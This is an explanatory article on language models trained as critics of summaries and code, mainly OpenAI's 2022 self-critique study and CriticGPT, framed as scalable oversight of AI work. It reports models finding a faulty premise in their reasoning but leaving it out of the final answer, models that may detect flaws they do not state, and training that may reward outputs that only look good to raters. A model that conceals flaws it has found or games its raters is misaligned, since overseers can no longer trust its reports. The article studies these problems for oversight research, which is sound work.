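# Language models as critics of flawed arguments, code and alignment proposals

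## What a critic model does and how its criticism is scored

A critic model is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that receives a piece of work and writes a critique of it, which is ordinary text containing one or more objections. The work can be a program, a proof, a scientific paper, a philosophical argument or a plan for making AI systems safe. A person or another model then has to act on the critique. A programmer fixes the bug or dismisses the comment, a person grading a chatbot's answers lowers a grade, or a second model rewrites the answer to meet the objection.

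*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) gives an example of a critique. The task was to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king called Steve, and the answer placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The one-sentence critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. A reader can then find the word "Minecraft" in the story and correct the summary.

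The demand for critics comes largely from how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters overlook a kind of mistake, training can favour answers that contain it. Saunders and colleagues worried that a model might therefore learn to give solutions that look good to the rater but are systematically flawed.

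Even experienced raters miss errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compares human reviewers with CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review, but they still missed many bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mostly to short reviews, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs. Researchers use the name scalable oversight for methods that help people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. Showing people a critique of the work is one of the simplest of these methods.

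### Is checking easier than producing?

A critique helps only if a person can check it more easily than the work it criticises. The usual source for this assumption is *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper that proposes recursive reward modelling. In this plan, a user trains a first agent by rating what it does. When a second agent takes on work too long or too technical for the user to rate alone, the first agent helps by summarising, checking details or pointing out omissions. The second agent then helps the user rate a third, and so on.

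Leike and colleagues gave the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Rating the novel properly would mean reading all of it, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose. This works only if each helper's task is simpler than the task it helps to assess. They therefore explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". They left open whether one helper's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next agent.

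Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives two everyday examples of work that is easier to check than to produce. A sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check, and a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build but anyone can quickly try it out. The website is a weaker example, because trying it out shows whether the photographs load but not whether a stranger can read private messages.

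Leike and colleagues also offered an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. One such problem is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a trip, but checking a proposed one is fast. Most researchers believe that P, the class of problems a computer can quickly solve, is smaller than NP.

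The agent looks for some x that passes the user's test φ, written ∃x φ(x). With a helper, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). In criticism, x is the work, y is any objection a critic might raise, and φ(x, y) holds when the work survives the objection, so work is good if it survives every objection.

This analogy is weaker than it seems, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The belief that P is smaller than NP therefore compares solving with checking only for those problems. For other tasks, checking can be harder than producing an answer. It is easy to write a program that stops, for example, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it stops. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a more general reason. As the share of acceptable answers grows, producing one gets easier, while a checker may still have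 to separate borderline answers from wrong ones. But checking can stay easy even when acceptable answers are plentiful, as with odd numbers, which can be checked with a single division.

Leike and colleagues said their assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one fails for yes-or-no questions, but they thought it would hold again if the user also demanded an explanation. Saunders and colleagues were less sure that a simpler question always exists. Judging a plan to solve climate change may require answers to economic questions, and those may depend on predictions about the climate. *The Verification Horizon*, which deals with AI agents that write code, treats checking the work as harder than producing it, because any automatic check only approximates what the user wanted, users leave much of what they want unstated, and training widens the gap between the check and what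 the user wanted.

Relying on a critic, though, requires only the narrower assumption that deciding whether a suggested bug is real is much easier than finding it. Jan Leike argued for this in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. A reviewer has to look everywhere to certify that a program has no security hole, but can start at line 40 to confirm a hole reported there. The argument is persuasive when the objection is true. When it is false, there is no flaw to demonstrate, and the reviewer may have to understand much of the program before rejecting it. A critic's silence also doesn't establish that the work is sound.

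Measurements on language models give the assumption some support, though less than the headline result suggests. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested step-by-step checking in difficult mathematics and had three models mark the steps of their own solutions. The models' marks consistently agreed with those of human annotators on a larger share of steps than the models had got right. But a model that approved every step would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps it had got right, so its two shares would be equal. The result therefore shows only that the models marked their steps more accurately than they would have by approving all of them.

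A model that is good at producing answers is not necessarily good at checking them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) cites evidence that the two skills are correlated but treats checking as a distinct ability. In the experiments of *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training models to solve problems did not bring a corresponding improvement in judging their own solutions, but training them only to judge improved their problem-solving about as much as direct training did. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for several different things: the gap between recalling a fact and recognising it, between carrying out a computation and checking it, and between producing better writing and preferring it. A gap in one of these is weak evidence for a gap in another.

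### Recall, precision and the share of flawed work

A critic can miss a real error or report one that does not exist. Recall is the share of real errors that the critic reports. Precision is the share of the critic's objections that are correct. The false alarm rate is the share of sound pieces of work in which the critic reports a fault.

An invented flaw, which papers often call a hallucinated bug, is an objection to a fault that does not exist. A nitpick is an objection that is true but too minor to matter for the task. Nitpicks count as correct, so a critic that raises only nitpicks can have perfect precision and still waste the reader's time.

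McAleese and colleagues compare two critiques of the same program to show why it is hard to combine all this into one grade. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other makes no false claims and raises two quibbles. The first is probably more useful, but the second would do better on a count of errors. Their raters therefore gave separate scores from 1 to 7 for whether a critique caught a known bug, missed any severe problem, contained a nitpick or contained a "fake problem".

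Recall and precision are both easy to raise at the other's expense. A critic that objects to everything will miss little, and one that objects only to blatant errors will seldom be wrong. Precision also depends on something outside the critic altogether, namely how much of the work is flawed. Take a critic with 80% recall and a 20% false alarm rate, and let it either flag or pass each of 1,000 answers:

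| | 100 answers flawed | 500 answers flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers flagged | 80 | 400 |
| Sound answers flagged | 180 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 80% |
| Flawed answers missed | 20 | 100 |

The critic is the same in both columns. In the first column, more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong. If p is the share of answers that are flawed, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). This share falls to about 4% when ten of the thousand answers are flawed.

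Flawed work tends to be far more common in test sets than in ordinary work. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects solutions to hard questions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and other fields, with expert notes on the errors. Its set of graduate-level science questions has 191 sound solutions and 191 flawed ones, and its set on mathematical theorems has 95 of each. Precision on such a set is therefore a poor guide to precision on ordinary work.

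Combined scores such as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, also need careful interpretation. Recchia and colleagues calculate F1 for recognising *sound* solutions, so a model that approved everything would score 0.67 on a set where half the solutions are sound. The best model on the science questions scored 0.80.

### Who decides whether an objection is correct

Calculating any of these figures requires deciding which objections are correct. The cleanest way is to have a computer check them. In one of the tasks Saunders and colleagues built for this purpose, a model adds two six-digit numbers and the critic has to name a wrong digit and give the right one, so a few lines of code can mark both the sum and the critique. With ordinary software, a tester can run the program or try the attack that a claimed security hole would permit. But a failed test doesn't prove that the critic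 named the cause of the failure, and a program can pass every test and still have bugs in cases nobody thought to test. Many objections, such as a complaint that code is hard to maintain, can't be checked by running the code.

Testers can instead plant errors. For CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They also tried each bug on an existing critic, aiming for bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. Recall is then easy to measure as the share of planted bugs that a critic finds. Precision is harder to measure because the program may also contain bugs that nobody planted, and a tester who relies on the list of planted bugs would count a correct report of one as false.

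Planted errors also differ from natural ones, which arise in ordinary work. McAleese and colleagues found that the planted bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to spot, than those in a comparison set of natural bugs. The comparison set was itself biased, since it held only bugs that a rater had already noticed. The difference also affected training, where one version of CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

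Another option is to ask whoever wrote the work whether the criticism is right. Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries, record the flaw they had hidden, and later judge whether other people's critiques had found it. These writers knew the answer and had no reason to conceal it. Someone who wrote a real paper or program also knows the work well, but may have a reputation to protect or may accept a harmless change just to end the discussion. If the writer never replies, the criticism is neither confirmed nor refuted.

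The remaining method is expert rating, which can handle any kind of objection and is often the only option for arguments with no agreed answer. Its weakness is that raters disagree. When Saunders and colleagues asked people to compare critiques of summaries, the raters agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared the summaries themselves, so by this measure the criticism was no easier to judge than the work. McAleese and colleagues found that their contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but agreed considerably more when they were given a description of a planted bug.

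Using another model to rate the criticism saves money, but that model's ratings can also be unreliable. Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model to decide whether a critic's description of an error matched the expert's, and they warn that the model may favour certain styles of explanation.

### Detecting, stating and judging

Readers can also misread a score by mistaking which ability it measures. Detecting means saying whether work contains a flaw, stating means writing down what the flaw is, and judging means deciding whether someone else's objection is correct. Saunders and colleagues trained their models on all three as separate tasks because a model can be good at one and poor at another.

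A model can detect a flaw from clues that have nothing to do with it. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a summariser's style, guess that this person's summaries tend to be bad, and be right without locating any mistake. A person who receives only the verdict has nothing to check. A model may also detect some flaws that it cannot put into words, and more practice at writing critiques might not help with those.

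Critics can also catch bugs that detectors miss. McAleese and colleagues trained separate detectors to tell whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues scored models from 2024 and 2025 both on detecting that a solution was flawed and on stating the error. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. The best model identified the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. Even a model given the correct solution as well matched the experts' description of the error only 79% of the time, so part of the shortfall may come from ambiguity about where an argument first goes wrong. A critic scored only on its verdicts would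 get credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if its reason was bad.

Judges also have difficulty with faulty reasoning. In another test by Recchia and colleagues, a model received a programming question, a proposed solution and an argument about whether the solution was correct. The best model was very good at telling whether the argument had reached the right verdict, with an F1 of 0.97, and it could explain what was wrong with a bad argument 77% of the time. The researchers then kept only the arguments that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, such as one that correctly concludes that a program is broken but identifies the wrong line as the cause. The best model explained the fault in 40% of these, compared with a human expert baseline of 26%. The experts agreed with one another so little on this set that some of the arguments may have had no single fault to find.

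## OpenAI's 2022 experiment with critics of summaries

Saunders and colleagues were among the first to train a language model to write critiques. Their critic worked on summaries of short texts, which a person can check unaided in about ten minutes. Contractors for OpenAI read a short story, a Wikipedia page or a news article, wrote questions about particular aspects of it, and answered each question with a summary of up to a paragraph. Most passages also came with a question about something they did not cover, so the right answer was an empty summary. The contractors produced over 6,000 summaries of more than 2,000 passages.

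### Training by imitation

The team gathered training data in rounds, because the contractors needed a model's summaries to criticise. A first model learned to summarise from the contractors' examples. The contractors then listed the flaws in its summaries, roughly from most to least serious. Each criticism had to be specific and concern a single flaw, so "This answer could be better" was not acceptable. They graded each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one below. In the last round, they read model-written critiques and marked the ones that pointed out a real flaw.

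OpenAI trained the model on about 15,000 human critiques of summaries. The model learned to produce the critique that a contractor had written when given a passage, a question and a summary. The team used no reinforcement learning, so the critic was unlikely to raise objections that no contractor would have raised. The same model also learned to write summaries, so that the critic would have whatever knowledge the summariser had. It also learned to estimate the probability that people would find a flaw in a given summary and the probability that they would find a given critique helpful.

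The critiques could be petty. For a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, the largest model produced five critiques, all about the misspelt word "principals". Three gave the correct spelling, "principles", while the other two proposed adding an "l" or an "a". Overall, contractors found the best model's critiques helpful more often than those from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in general, but much less often than those written by a human.

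### What people found with the critic's help

The main experiment used summaries written by the model, summaries written by people, and summaries that people had deliberately made misleading. For each kind, one contractor looked for flaws alone, while another saw eight critiques by the model and could copy any of them with a click. Neither had a time limit.

Contractors who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws, in both the model's summaries and those written by people. With critiques, the share of the model's summaries in which contractors found fault rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. In an earlier trial, contractors listed 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, while the average time stayed at about six minutes.

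Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to a better judgement. The largest increases were in minor flaws and omissions, although contractors also found more major and critical errors. They edited only 15% of the critiques they used, and may have accepted some that were wrong. The misleading summaries are a better test, because their writers knew which flaw they had planted and judged the objections themselves.

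| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid objections per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of objections that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The critiques therefore raised recall without making the contractors' objections noticeably less accurate. Each recall figure has a standard error of about five points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Even with help, contractors missed the planted flaw more than half the time. Going by these figures, the number of invalid objections also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, because contractors raised more objections overall.

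*AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a forum post by someone who used to work with the OpenAI team, treats the results on planted flaws as the cleanest evidence in the paper. In a randomly chosen example from the post, a misleading summary claims that soldiers came to take Yafa's mother. The critic correctly objected that they had taken her father, but a contractor working alone also caught the error. The post describes the work as promising but not yet a convincing demonstration. It suggests that the clearest test would be whether critiques help people rate ordinary summaries faster and more accurately.

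Saunders and colleagues also asked contractors to compare summaries, using the pooled judgement of five unassisted people as the right answer. Critiques written by people made a single contractor significantly more accurate, but critiques written by the model produced only small gains that could not be distinguished from noise. The team dropped the experiment because detecting an effect required too much labelling. The evidence that the critic helped people find flaws is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improved their overall verdicts.

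### Larger models

The team compared five models of different ability. The stronger models' summaries were harder to criticise. Contractors could find no flaw in more than 30% of the strongest model's summaries, against fewer than 15% of the weakest model's. But the stronger models were also more likely to write a helpful critique of their own flawed summaries, so their skill at criticism improved by more than enough to offset the added difficulty. The trend was less consistent on arithmetic, logic and other tasks that a program could mark, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental.

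Only the larger models could improve their summaries by revising them. Critiques helped most when the model wrote several and used the one it scored as most helpful. But asking a large model for a better summary without a critique also worked, and choosing the best of eight such revisions may have worked better than using critiques.

### Detecting a flaw without being able to state it

A critic can only alert a reviewer to flaws that it describes. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a summary is flawed, but its critique is a quibble about spelling. The reviewer dismisses the quibble and approves the summary, without ever seeing the model's evidence of a flaw. If that approval is used in training, the model that wrote the summary is rewarded for flawed work.

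Developers could try to avoid this by training directly on the model's probability of a flaw. But the model learns that probability from human labels, so it can miss the same flaws the labellers miss. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security hole that nobody has discovered. Labellers wouldn't flag it, so a model trained on their labels wouldn't learn to reject code that contains it. A critic might still describe the hole in a way that a programmer could confirm.

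To measure how much a model fails to put into words, the paper compares generation, or writing an answer, with discrimination and critique, its terms for detecting a flaw and stating it. Discrimination and critique each serve as a way of choosing between two summaries that the same model has written for the same question:

1. For generation, the researchers keep one of the two summaries at random.
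2. For discrimination, they keep the summary to which the model assigns the lower probability of a flaw.
3. For critique, the model writes an objection to each summary. A person decides whether each objection is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers keep the summary with the less serious valid objection.

People then judge the quality of the summaries each method kept. One measure is how often a kept summary beats one drawn at random from the same pair. Random choice scores 50%. A perfect chooser would score 75%, because half the time the random draw is the same summary, which counts as half a win, and otherwise the kept summary wins. If the three scores are G, D and C, then D − G shows how much the model's own verdicts can improve its output, and D − C shows how much is lost when a person has to rely on its written objections.

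This design has the advantage of comparing answers to the same question. A model could predict many bad answers just by recognising hard questions, but that wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

On summaries, the models did better at discrimination than at critique, and the gap was about the same at every model size. The gap also appeared in a logic task where the model had to make every clause of a formula true. On addition and multiple-choice reading questions, the models did better at critique. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), leaves out the addition and reading results and concludes that the models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate".

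That conclusion is plausible for summaries, but the comparison favors critique over discrimination. A critic can propose a possible flaw for a person or program to reject if it is wrong, whereas a discriminator has to rely on its own estimate. Saunders and colleagues suspected that this explained the reversed results, but they did not test it. The same advantage would make the gap on summaries look smaller than it is.

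Other features of the design could make the gap look larger than it is. A discriminator can rely on clues such as a writer's style, and the critic had only one attempt per summary. When people saw eight critiques instead of one, critique improved but still seemed to fall short of discrimination. The final quality ratings came from contractors, and the main experiment had shown that contractors working alone overlooked many flaws.

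The researchers avoided some of these problems in a further test by pairing each misleading summary with an honest one by the same contractor, so that the right choice was known and recognising the writer didn't help. The model's direct estimate of which summary was flawed was more accurate than a choice based on its critiques, however many it wrote. But a model rather than a person scored the critiques for helpfulness, and it may have favoured nitpicks over serious objections. The test therefore can't distinguish a failure to state flaws from a failure to recognise which critique matters.

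In the forum thread *OpenAI: GPT-based LLMs show ability to discriminate between...*, one reply argued that a model's failure to state a flaw proves little until researchers have tried better prompts, such as asking it to explain step by step what is wrong, and have sampled many critiques and kept the best. Another suggested that a model, like a person with a gut feeling, may not have an explanation, in which case better prompts would not produce one.

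### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. Many later tests score only the model's verdict. *CriticBench* (2024) does this partly because reliable human ratings of written critiques are expensive. *Tampered ML* (2026) has models choose the sounder of two machine-learning experiment designs, one of which has a planted flaw. Frontier models missed many of the flaws, but the test doesn't measure whether they could explain the ones they caught.

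The closest recent evidence is *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compared the verdicts of 19 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with their reasons. Each model read two responses to a request, listed its five most important reasons for preferring one, and then chose. Even the best models' lists included only about 40% of a human expert's reasons.

In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly preferred the second of two responses. The expert had given four reasons, including that the first response left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. o3's explanation matched three of these reasons, while o3-mini's matched none and instead cited the second response's emojis and its heading, which claimed that the advertisements were under 100 characters. Across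 the test, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the experts' reasons.

The 40% figure somewhat understates what the models could explain. Some experts gave six or seven reasons, and a list of five can't match them all. A correct reason that the expert had left out also received no credit. But neither problem explains why two models with similar verdicts differed so much in their reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found a similar mismatch using the same collection of human preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the correct choice but gave a flawed critique in 26% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 34%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored the critiques, so its own figure may be too low.

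These results show that good verdicts still often come with poor reasons, but they do not show that the models had better reasons and failed to state them. o3-mini may have had no better reason for its choice than the emojis. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer offer a more direct way to look for unreported flaws. *RPCBench* (2026) gave seven such models requests for recommendations that rested on a faulty premise. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses (about 21%), the reasoning identified the faulty premise but the final answer did not mention it. In these cases the models failed to report a flaw they had found, and an overseer who read the reasoning would have seen it.

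A model's written reasoning does not always show whether it has dealt with an error. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted errors in a model's reasoning on school mathematics problems. Sometimes the model reached the right answer without ever correcting the error in writing. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, identified at least 98.6% of these silent recoveries in tests with new kinds of planted error. This is closer to what Saunders and colleagues had in mind, since the model compensated for an error it never flagged in its text. But compensating for an error in one's own arithmetic is a narrower skill than explaining to someone else why their work is wrong.

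Scale alone is unlikely to close the gap. Wang and colleagues found that when they trained models only to reach the right verdict, the models' reasons moved further from those of human experts. A model rewarded only when both its verdict and its reasons were right gave 37% of the experts' reasons, compared with 25% under verdict-only training.

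## CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code

OpenAI's 2022 model for critiquing summaries learned by imitating critiques that people had written. McAleese and colleagues trained its successor, CriticGPT (June 2024), using RLHF, with people rating critiques that models had written. A critic trained this way can learn to raise objections that its raters would not have thought of, as long as the raters can recognise that the objections are correct.

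CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, receives a question and the Python code that ChatGPT wrote in reply, then quotes passages of the code and comments on each. In one example, the code was supposed to open a file only if it was inside a directory called /safedir, so it checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT wrote that someone could get around the check with a similarly named directory, such as /safedir_old, or with a symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another location.

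Both objections are right. But the function that CriticGPT recommended instead would stop only the first trick, because it compares path names without following links. The same critique also presented a quibble, that the code opened files only for reading, as a possible security problem.

### Training on planted bugs

The training data came from contractors in the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The process had three steps:

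1. A contractor plants a bug in one of ChatGPT's answers and describes it. If an existing critic catches the bug in all three attempts, the contractor plants a trickier one.
2. The contractor rates and ranks four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth is the contractor's own description of the bug.
3. The team trains a reward model on the contractors' overall rankings, then uses it to train the critic.

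For example, one answer contained a function that made a list of n separate empty lists with `[[] for _ in range(n)]`. A contractor replaced that expression with `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but repeats a single list n times. Adding an item to one of the lists then adds it to all of them. A critique that explains this bug should rank above one about the function's name.

OpenAI did not strictly enforce the rule about three attempts, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both the critics and the researchers. The team also twice replaced the critic that contractors tested against. Contractors designed many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

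Planting bugs takes effort, but it lets the contractors who rank critiques tell at least which ones caught the planted bug. The team could have used unaltered answers instead, but then a contractor who didn't know what was wrong with a program would have to check every claim in every critique, and might not notice a serious bug that all the critiques missed. Many unaltered answers also have no serious bug to find.

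McAleese and colleagues tested this by training critics only on rankings for unaltered code. With the same amount of computation, these critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that contractors disagreed too much about critiques of unaltered code, so the reward model learned from inconsistent rankings. This fits their finding that contractors agreed more when they had a description of the bug. But GPT-4 rather than people scored this comparison, and the experiment doesn't establish whether the critics did worse because raters disagreed or because there were too few serious bugs to learn from.

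### Searching for a longer critique

Reinforcement learning led the critic to raise few objections, which were more often right, but its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. The team corrected for this with Force Sampling Beam Search, a search that runs each time the critic is used and needs no further training.

The search forces the model to quote another passage of the code, which the model then has to comment on. In the first round, the model writes four continuations and the search keeps the best two. In each of the next three rounds, the model writes four continuations of both. That makes 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28 candidates, where the 1 stands for the first round, which has only one starting point. The search chooses among them by the following score:

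score = reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

The bonus λ controls how much the search favours long critiques. Suppose that a critique commenting on two passages gets 1.0 from the reward model, while one commenting on five gets 0.4 because raters would probably dislike some of the comments. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the short critique scores higher, at 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one scores higher, at 1.9 to 1.6. The long critique is more likely to mention the serious bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented bug.

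McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the bonus and found that larger ones made critiques more comprehensive but also led to more nitpicks and invented bugs. For most of their results they used a middle value, which produced four comments per critique on average. Applying the search to ChatGPT also made its critiques more comprehensive, but they never became as precise as CriticGPT's.

This curve exaggerates how much accuracy the longer critiques lose. Contractors rated whether a critique contained *at least one* nitpick or invented bug, so one spurious comment among five counted as much as one on its own. If each comment independently had a 10% chance of being spurious, 19% of two-comment critiques and 41% of five-comment critiques would contain a spurious comment, even though the individual comments were equally reliable. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) notes that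 the CriticGPT results are preferences or comparisons of whole critiques. They don't give the share of individual comments that were correct.

The team did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because collecting ratings and training a model for each setting was too expensive. A later OpenAI team, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), suggests in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the best setting depends on who uses the criticism. They accept over-sensitive checks when training a model to write code, but favour precision in a reviewer for programmers, who stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

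### Comparison with human reviewers

For the human baseline, contractors wrote their own critiques of the same code. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4% of tasks. Other contractors, who were given a description of the known bug, then compared four critiques at a time without knowing their source.

The natural bugs came from ordinary ChatGPT answers in which an earlier rater had pointed out a clear problem. On these, the raters' preferences were as follows:

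| Comparison on natural bugs | Preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% |
| Person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The paper gives 69% confidence intervals of two to three points either side, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals. A 95% interval for the first figure would run from roughly 58% to 67%, well above 50%. The first and third figures are easy to confuse because both round to 63%. The comparison with people is in the paper's abstract, and the one with ChatGPT is in OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024).

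On code with planted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs. But ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, also caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, so much of CriticGPT's advantage over them came from the underlying model.

OpenAI's choice of bugs probably put the models at a disadvantage in both tests, which makes their lead more convincing. People had already noticed every natural bug, and contractors had tried to plant bugs that a critic would sometimes miss. But their lead was only over typical contractors, and the researchers thought it was surely possible to find people who could beat the models.

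The benefit of CriticGPT's special training is harder to measure, because the ChatGPT in these comparisons had received more training than CriticGPT. The researchers therefore trained another version of ChatGPT with about as much computation as CriticGPT. Even without the search, CriticGPT caught more natural bugs than this version and made fewer spurious claims. For planted bugs, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to catch as many as CriticGPT did without the search. That estimate is a simple extrapolation, and it is based on the type of bug CriticGPT had practised on.

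Both models made nitpicks and reported nonexistent bugs far more often than the human contractors did, though CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. In one critique of an encryption program, at least one of CriticGPT's warnings described a problem that did not exist. All the code in both test sets had a known bug, so the tests don't measure how often critics raise false alarms about sound code.

### People working with the critic

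To test people working with CriticGPT, OpenAI gave contractors a form already filled in with the model's critique. Contractors often deleted the model's comments or left them unchanged, but less often reworded them or added their own.

People working with CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Their rate of nitpicks and invented bugs fell between that of people alone and that of CriticGPT alone. On natural bugs, no setting of CriticGPT's search matched the teams on both comprehensiveness and avoiding spurious claims.

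*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes CriticGPT as a case where the human-AI team could not outperform the AI alone. This is right about comprehensiveness, and raters preferred the teams' critiques and CriticGPT's critiques to unaided human ones about equally often. But the description leaves out that the teams made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT did, which matters if someone has to act on every comment.

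A filter also works only if the person can recognise a false objection. OpenAI acknowledged that contractors sometimes made rating mistakes after seeing bugs the model had invented. Experiments by Jain and colleagues suggest that the form of the assistance affects how often people make such mistakes. In these experiments, people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with or without help from an AI fact-checker. On its own, the fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unassisted people.

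The researchers then let people decide only the 280 of the 1,918 sentences on which the AI was least confident. People were right about 71% of these and the AI about 61%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. Showing people the AI's search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's explanations, confidence and verdicts, they relied on the AI too much.

Each CriticGPT critique combines both kinds of help, since it quotes the code, which a contractor can inspect, and asserts that something is wrong with it. A pre-filled form may further encourage contractors to accept the assertion. Assistance may also need to change over time. As people in the fact-checking study gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and assistance that steered them more strongly towards an answer made them less accurate.

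### Errors in "flawless" answers

CriticGPT also found problems outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran a version without the search on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to programming, that a contractor had rated "flawless". Whenever the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

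The two samples are different, so the comparison doesn't show that critiques made people four times as likely to notice a bad answer. The 24% comes only from answers that the critic had flagged. These probably contained more errors, so reviewers might have found more problems in them even without seeing the critiques. The reviewers in the first group also saw a specific objection, which could help them notice a real error or persuade them that there was an error when there wasn't.

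Whether the critic found more bad answers overall also depends on how many it flagged. If it flagged 250 of 1,000 answers, reviewers would find 60 serious problems among them, as many as a second rating of all 1,000 would find at the 6% rate. The critic would have saved 750 reviews without increasing the number of errors found. A better test would randomly assign the flagged answers to reviewers with and without the critique, and have experts settle the disagreements.

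The result shows that a critic can direct reviewers to answers worth a second look, but in about three-quarters of the flagged answers, reviewers found no problem they thought serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Prioritising answers whose critiques the reward model scored highly made reviewers more likely to find a problem and reduced the share of invented problems.

### Did the critic improve people's final judgements?

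OpenAI wanted better critiques so that contractors would give more accurate ratings, but most of the experiments evaluated only the critiques. The exception tested contractors' accuracy on difficult competition-style programming problems. Contractors saw one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running any code. The critiques did not significantly improve their accuracy.

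McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was outmatched. They had to sample many solutions from ChatGPT to find problems that would challenge the contractors, and the critic then got one attempt at each solution they kept. They also used an early critic without the search. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the finished CriticGPT, but neither it nor the comparison of summaries in OpenAI's 2022 study established that model critiques lead people to better verdicts.

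The paper also doesn't test whether training on ratings made with a critic's help produces a better chatbot. That would require training one model on assisted ratings and another on unassisted ratings, then comparing the code they write. The researchers assumed that catching more bugs would help, but noted that a critic might also introduce its own biases. If it consistently praised one programming style, for example, training could push the chatbot towards that style whether or not the code was correct.

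Another limit is that CriticGPT trained on short answers, averaging about 300 to 400 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and never had to look through several files. Its critique format also suits bugs that a reviewer can point to in one place. If two functions each look reasonable and fail only when used together, there is no single faulty line to quote.

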